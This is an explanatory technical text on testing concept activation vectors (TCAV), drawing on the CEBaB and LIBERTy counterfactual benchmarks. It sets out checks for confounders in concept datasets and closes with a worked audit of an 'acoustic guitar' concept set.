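Text is easier to edit than a recording of a heartbeat. To build the *CEBaB* benchmark, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews so that one aspect changed and everything else stayed the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or unmentioned. For example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter becomes one that calls the lobster terrible and keeps the rest. The project produced 15,089 texts from 2,299 original reviews.

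Five other workers then labelled each aspect of every text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99 per cent of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended label.

Two texts from the same original that differ in the label of only one aspect form an edit pair. The pair gives a measured effect on any network $f$ that predicts the rating:

$$\text{effect} = f(x_{\text{edited}}) - f(x_{\text{original}})$$

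Averaging over pairs gives the causal concept effect that Goyal and colleagues defined. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to predict the rating. The next table shows the average change in its prediction, in stars, when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Change in people's ratings | Change in the network's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
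| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The network gives service and ambiance more weight than people do. An explanation of the network should reproduce the last column, even where people would disagree with it.

### How far TCAV was from the measured effects

A TCAV score describes a whole class, but each edit pair gives an effect for one review. Abraham and colleagues therefore used the sensitivity instead of the score, computing it for each of the five ratings and squeezing it into the range from −1 to 1. They compared this list of five numbers with the measured changes in the five probabilities. Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, compares only the directions of the two lists. It is 0 if the directions are the same, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

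| Method, for BERT | Cosine distance | Error in size | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Similar real review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

The last method takes another real review with the same aspect labels as the edited text and uses the network's output for it. TCAV's directions were no better than random guesses for any of the four networks tested, whether they predicted two, three or five ratings. Its total error was lower than that of random guessing, but this probably isn't a success. TCAV's two errors are nearly equal, as they would be if its estimates were near zero, because the error would then be about equal to the size of the true effect.

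Much of the failure comes from the concept dataset. The positives for "food" were reviews that mention the food, whether in praise or complaint, and the negatives were reviews that don't mention it. The CAV therefore points towards "mentions food", whereas many of the edits turn praise into complaint or the reverse. TCAV also gets no information about which way an edit goes. If its estimate is the same for an improvement and the matching deterioration, and its cosine with the improvement's effect is $c$, then its cosine with the deterioration's effect is $-c$, and the two distances, $1-c$ and $1+c$, average 1.

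CEBaB is therefore strong evidence against interpreting these CAVs as effects of food quality, but weaker evidence against TCAV in general. A fairer test would contrast praise for the food with complaints about it and check only whether the sensitivity has the right sign.

### Why paired edits cancel what stays fixed

Abraham and colleagues used the pairs only for measurement and learned their CAVs from ordinary reviews, but pairs also make good concept datasets. If $r_i$ is the activation due to everything in review $i$ except the concept, and adding the concept shifts the activations by $u$, the difference within the pair is $(r_i + u) - r_i = u$. The rest of the review cancels in each pair, including attributes nobody has thought of.

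In the next table, the first unit of a layer responds to praise for the food and the second to friendly service.

| Pair | Food praised | Food criticised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly waiter in both texts | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Rude waiter in both texts | (2, −1) | (0, −1) | (2, 0) |
| The edit also changes the waiter | (2, 1) | (0, −1) | (2, 2) |

The first two pairs differ in service, but their average difference is (2, 0), which has only a food component. Replacing the second pair with the faulty third changes the average to (2, 1). For a review with gradient (−0.2, 1), the sensitivity then changes from −0.4 to +0.6. In general, if a share $q$ of the edits also adds a second attribute with direction $w$, the expected vector is $u + qw$, where $qw$ is the same confounding term as before.

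Such edits can pass validation. In one pair of edits of the same review, the first was meant to criticise the ambiance and reads "We hated our afternoon", while the second was meant to give no opinion of it and reads "We loved our afternoon". Most validators agreed that the second gave no such opinion, so the edit counted as successful, but people gave the first text one star and the second five. A CAV for ambiance learned from many such pairs would mostly encode general enthusiasm.

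Removing an aspect usually shortens the text, so pairs that contrast "mentioned" with "unmentioned" tend to differ in length. Pairing originals with edits can also add a difference in writing style if the edits are always on the same side of the pair. It is safer to pair two edits of the same original, one praising the aspect and one criticising it.

### Pairs written by language models

Language models make it easier to create paired texts. In *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote job applicants' statements, medical forum posts and interviews with nurses from lists of attributes. To make a pair, the team changed one attribute and had the model write the text again with the same template and the same background facts about the author. They also turned off random word choice, which would have added differences unrelated to the attribute.

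Thirteen people checked samples of the texts and found the requested attribute values 97.9 per cent of the time in the interviews and 100 per cent in the forum posts, but only 84.7 per cent in the job applications. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters sensitive attributes such as race. If it omits them equally often in both sets of texts, the vector shrinks to about 85 per cent of its length but keeps its direction, whereas omitting some values more often than others also changes the direction.

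The bigger difficulty for CAVs comes from a deliberate design choice. The team wrote equations for how attributes influence one another, so changing one attribute can also change those that depend on it. In one pair of interviews, the nurse changes from male to female and also moves from the psychiatric department to intensive care. Changing gender shifts the department's value by half a category before it is rounded to a whole one, so about half of the gender pairs should also differ in department. Such pairs are right for measuring the total effect of gender, including its effect through the department. However, a CAV learned from them would encode both gender and department, so its label should name both.

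The benchmark also tested CAVs, though not TCAV scores. ConceptShap, a method that divides credit for a network's predictions among several concepts, used the CAVs to rank the attributes. In two examples that Toker and colleagues report, it found only one of the three most influential attributes.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) checks each pair automatically. A language model edits the text, then labels the new version. The method accepts the edit if the target concept has changed and no more than a set number of other concepts have changed with it. The limit is one in the paper's worked example, but it should be zero for a concept dataset, because a side effect that recurs in the same direction becomes a confounder. Even then, the check covers only the concepts on the list, and if the same model writes and labels the text, it may repeat its mistakes.

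## How can you check that a concept dataset is clean enough?

Of the eight checks an analyst can run, relabelling, accuracy, sorting and cosine similarities do not involve the class under study. Running these first lets the analyst repair the dataset before computing any TCAV score, which removes the temptation to stop repairing once the score looks right.

### Relabel a sample

The analyst draws perhaps 100 examples at random from each set, mixes them, hides the labels and asks two people whether each example shows the concept. The share of positives that lack the concept estimates $a$, and the share of negatives that have it estimates $b$. If the errors are random, a share $1-a-b$ of the signal remains. These estimates are rough. Finding 12 errors in 100 examples is compatible with a true rate of 7 to 20 per cent, and finding none in 50 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 6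 per cent.

The same people should also note other attributes, such as singing, genre and recording quality. You can then use their notes to estimate how much the sets differ on each attribute and to see whether the wrong examples have something in common. This won't detect differences in attributes that nobody thought to note.

Only human readers can catch some faults. In a study reported in *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), 31 people rated pairs of texts that were meant to differ in whether a concept was present, and they judged only 66 per cent of the pairs clean. None of the ten pairs for "moral valence" was clean, because each set a morally good text against a morally bad one, so the negatives still expressed the concept. A classifier separates such pairs perfectly and the resulting direction is stable, but that direction represents good versus bad instead of moral versus neutral.

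### Measure accuracy on held-out examples

The accuracy of a CAV's classifier on new examples indicates whether the layer contains usable information about the difference between the positive and negative examples, but not whether the network uses that information. Clips from the same song must not be split between the training and test sets. The test set should also contain equal numbers of positives and negatives, because with 50 positives and 950 negatives, a classifier that always predicts "negative" is 95 per cent accurate.

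As the melanoma experiment suggested, low accuracy can come from the test labels as well as from the CAV. If the errors in those labels are random, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} - 0.5 = (1-a-b)\,(\text{true accuracy} - 0.5)$$

High accuracy, on the other hand, can come from a confounder. Suppose a classifier detects singing and nothing else, and singing occurs in a share $p_1$ of the positives and $p_0$ of the negatives. Its accuracy at "detecting guitar" is

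$$\frac{p_1 + (1-p_0)}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{p_1 - p_0}{2}$$

With shares of 70 and 20 per cent, this is 75 per cent. With shares of 95 and 5 per cent, it is 95 per cent, even though the classifier has no information about guitars. Held-out examples from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because they contain the same gap between the shares.

A small test set makes the measured accuracy noisy. Kim and colleagues held out a test set one third the size of the training set. With 100 training images, that is 33 test images, and a measured accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

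### Test on a second source

Testing the CAV on a second collection can show whether it depends on something peculiar to the first. Both the positives and the negatives should come from the second collection, or the difference in source will help the classifier tell them apart. AUC is a better measure here than accuracy because a change of source may shift every activation by a similar amount, which moves all the examples relative to the classifier's threshold without changing their ranking.

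In a sharper version of this test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of their test pictures with random images that did not contain the concept. The average accuracy of classifier vectors fell from 83 to 55 per cent, and that of difference-of-means vectors from 80 to 54 per cent, barely above guessing. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the edited pictures looked unnatural. But on the same pictures, the accuracy of CAVs fitted to the outlines of the objects fell only from 63 to 59 per cent, though they had less accuracy to lose.

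In text, you can check for a suspected confounder by masking the words associated with it. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of concepts in language models, masked the words most strongly tied to a related concept (for example, "contrast" when testing "hedging") and retested the classifiers. No concept showed a large, systematic fall in AUC. Masking tests only the confounders the analyst already suspects. Testing on data from a second source also has a limit, since it misses any confounder that both sources share.

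### Sort unseen examples

Sorting examples can reveal confounders that nobody suspected. The analyst takes examples that weren't used to learn the CAV, sorts them by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV, and looks at the top and bottom of the list.

Kim and colleagues suggest sorting pictures with a CAV to reveal biases in its concept examples. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a "CEO" CAV learned from ImageNet pictures, the top three were all pinstripes, which they connect with the suits and ties a CEO may wear. When they sorted neckties with a "model women" CAV, the top three pictures all showed women wearing neckties.

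The pinstripes are informative because the analyst was sorting pictures of stripes, not of CEOs. When the sorted examples lack the concept, something else must put some of them at the top. For "acoustic guitar", the analyst should therefore sort clips that listeners have confirmed contain no guitar. If the top clips are mostly folk songs with banjo, the CAV probably encodes folk music as well as guitar.

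Three pictures are too few to judge by, so it is better to count how often each attribute appears in the top 50 and compare that with how often it appears in the whole pool. Someone who doesn't know the CAV's label should describe what the top examples share, since people who know the label tend to see it in the examples. The middle of the list is worth checking too, because the extremes may be unusual.

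Sorting often misses confounders that always accompany the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found it less effective than localisation maps, which multiply the CAV by a picture's activations and sum the result at each position. A localisation map shows which parts of one picture count towards the concept, whereas the spatial norms described earlier show which positions a CAV draws on in general. In maps for "car", classifier vectors often responded to the road beneath the wheels as well as to the wheels themselves.

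### Compare related concepts

Cosine similarities between CAVs can reveal which other concepts a CAV encodes. On ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues found that the CAVs most similar to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the example pictures for "hedge" showed one beside a path or road, which may explain the unexpected similarity. Including pictures of hedges in gardens and fields could correct this fault in the examples.

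The analyst should use different negatives for the two CAVs, because shared negatives make any two CAVs more alike. Noise has the opposite effect and can hide a strong overlap. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the average cosines between repeated CAVs for each concept, with both sets redrawn every time. A rough correction is

$$\text{corrected cosine} = \frac{\text{observed cosine}}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}$$

We can test this formula on the single CAVs from the chest X-ray study by Maksudov and colleagues. The corrected cosine between the two collections is $0.10/\sqrt{0.27 \times 0.22} = 0.41$, the same value the researchers measured after averaging many CAVs.

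High similarity between two CAVs can come from the examples or from the network, and the similarity alone doesn't show which. Low similarity proves little, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out, because most pairs of directions in a large layer are nearly perpendicular. This check also covers only the concepts for which the analyst has a CAV.

### Replace the negatives

If a different set of negatives changes the score, the score partly reflects the choice of negatives. The analyst learns more by choosing new negatives that expose a particular confounder. In the earlier pop example, every clip had a sensitivity of −0.3 to guitar and +1 to singing, and 70 per cent of the positives contained singing. The next table varies only the share of negatives that contain singing.

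| Negatives with singing | Gap between the sets | Expected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 70% | 0 | −0.3 |
| 20% | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 0% | 0.7 | +0.4 |

The sign change shows that the conclusion about guitar depends on singing, and the balanced set gives the correct value. If the sensitivity barely changed from the first row to the last, singing could not be distorting the result much.

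Stable scores are weaker evidence because, as in the melanoma experiment, every set of negatives may leave the same confounder in place.

### Repeat at several layers

Nicolson and colleagues measured how often layers agree on the direction of an effect. If $f$ is the share of layers in which a concept's score lies above the null score, their agreement measure is

$$|2f - 1|$$

The score is 1 if every layer gives the same direction and 0 if the layers are evenly split between the two directions. With eight layers, picking each layer's direction by coin toss would give an average score of about 0.27.

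| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean agreement | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Evenly split (agreement of 0) | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Agreement of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

A mean agreement of 0.841 implies that, on average, about 92 per cent of layers fell on the majority side. Between a seventh and a quarter of the combinations had an agreement of 0.5 or less, so at least a quarter of their layers disagreed with the majority. Testing only one layer cannot reveal this disagreement.

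Disagreement between layers does not prove that a concept dataset is dirty. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Its classifiers were more than 93 per cent accurate in both layers, so accuracy does not show which result to trust. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that layers represent different parts of a concept. When they generated pictures to match the "car" CAV, early layers produced box-like shapes and later layers produced recognisable sections of cars.

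Agreement between layers does not prove that the dataset is clean, because the CAV in every layer comes from the same examples, including any confounder in them. Neighbouring layers may also agree just because they are close together. *E-TCAV* (2026) reports such agreement within a network's final block. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, instead tested five layers spaced evenly through the network. They recommend comparing the direction of the effect rather than its strength, because the apparent strength grows towards the output, where the rest of the network becomes nearly linear.

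### What the significance test cannot detect

The standard test compares scores from repeated runs with 0.5 or with the scores of random CAVs. It protects against effects that vary with the choice of random negatives, but not against a confounder that affects every run. If 70 per cent of the positives and about 20 per cent of each fresh negative set contain singing, the difference in singing between positives and negatives is nearly the same in every run. Thirty runs might average 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a $t$ of 18.6 against 0.5.

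Comparing with random CAVs does not reveal the confound either. Two random sets contain singing equally often on average, so random CAVs do not share the bias, and their scores average about 0.5. The confound makes the concept CAV differ from them, and that difference counts as evidence for the concept in the test.

The test can also be too lenient when there is no obvious confounder, because with enough runs even a small deviation caused by reusing the same positives becomes statistically significant.

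Pfau and colleagues ran the t-test on concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, pairing textures with the great white shark and colours with the apron, and it found a significant effect in every case. They propose a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept examples many times and learns a CAV from each shuffled version. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real CAV's score. To be significant, the real score must therefore be further from neutral than nearly all the individual shuffled scores, and extra runs cannot make a small deviation significant.

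They also took a step along the CAV instead of using the gradient, and measured how the class probability changed. The table gives the share of significant results for textures and the shark, before correction for multiple tests.

| Test | With TCAV's gradient | With an actual step |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

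After correction, the permutation test with an actual step gave no significant results for either the shark or the apron. Pfau and colleagues count all the significant results as false positives, but some may be real because, as they concede, nobody knows whether the network uses texture to recognise sharks.

An ordinary permutation test does not detect confounders, because shuffling the concept labels also evens out singing between the two sets. An analyst who has labels for singing can instead shuffle the concept labels separately among the clips with singing and those without, so that each shuffled version keeps the 70 and 20 per cent shares of singing. If the real CAV's score is no more extreme than the shuffled ones, singing is enough to explain that score.

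It also helps to check the concept's scores for other classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed a "dog" score for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using pictures of dogs as inputs. The score was about 0.7 for dog breeds and near 0.5 for most other classes, as one would hope. But in several late layers, scores were not clearly higher for dog breeds. The team attributes this to CAVs that missed the concept, not to a failure to separate the examples.

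### Compare the score with a known answer

None of these checks establishes that a TCAV score is right. Establishing that requires a case where the network's behaviour is known independently, as in Kim and colleagues' caption experiment with zebras, cabs and cucumbers.

The four networks in that experiment differed in how often a random word, such as "rabbit", had replaced the correct caption in their training pictures. The scores for the image concept followed the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, these scores were higher than those for the caption concept in all four networks. By comparison, 50 people who studied saliency maps from two of the networks identified the more important concept only 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

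The noise in this experiment was in the captions used to train the networks. The concept dataset was clean, since the researchers had constructed the caption examples. The result supports TCAV under known conditions but doesn't show that it still works when concept labels are noisy. Testing that would require keeping one network fixed and moving a growing share of the examples into the wrong set.

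If analysts can edit the concept in the input, they can make the comparison for single inputs, as CEBaB does for reviews. Pfau and colleagues trained a network on tissue images after raising the contrast of the cancerous samples. They then changed each test image's contrast by 3 per cent and recorded the change in the output. In an early layer, TCAV's sensitivities put 45 per cent of image pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In three later layers, the sensitivities ordered 68 to 70 per cent of pairs correctly, while taking an actual step along the same CAVs gave 83 to 91 per cent. So a good concept dataset can still give poor sensitivities for individual inputs.

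### A worked audit of an "acoustic guitar" set

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an analyst wants to know whether a genre classifier uses acoustic guitar to recognise country music. The positives are 300 clips tagged "acoustic guitar", and the negatives are 300 untagged clips from the same collection.

| Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel 100 clips from each set | 4 positives lack a guitar and 30 negatives have one, so the factor is 0.66. Folk and country make up 45% of the positives and 15% of the negatives. | Listen to all the negatives and remove those with a guitar. Watch for genre in the later checks. |
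| Held-out accuracy, on new songs | 82%. Detecting folk and country alone would give 65%. | Continue, because the CAV encodes more than genre. |
| Second collection | AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.76. | Compute no scores yet. Find out what the CAV has picked up. |
| Sort 400 guitar-free clips | 31 of the top 50 are folk or country, where chance would give about 6. | Rebuild the sets with equally many clips with and without guitar in every genre. This leaves 150 in each set. |
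| Cosine with a "folk" CAV, corrected for noise | It falls from 0.60 to 0.15 after the rebuild, and AUC on the second collection rises to 0.84. | Keep the rebuilt sets. |
| Replace the negatives | "Country" scores 0.72 with the rebuilt negatives, 0.69 with a second set matched by genre and 0.93 with random clips. | Use the matched negatives, and treat most of the rise to 0.93 as an effect of genre. |
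| Five layers across the network | Four lie above the null score and one below, an agreement of 0.6. | Report all five. |
| Permutation test, shuffling within each genre | Three layers pass at a threshold of 0.01, which is 0.05 divided by five layers. | Limit the claim to those three layers. |

The analyst can now report that, in three of the five layers, moving from guitar-free music towards guitar music of the same genre raises the "country" logit for about 70 per cent of country songs. The score of 0.93 would probably have passed the usual t-test too, but a claim about guitar based on it would have been too strong. If the CAVs from the within-genre shuffles had scored as high as the real one in every layer, the analyst should have made no claim about guitar.
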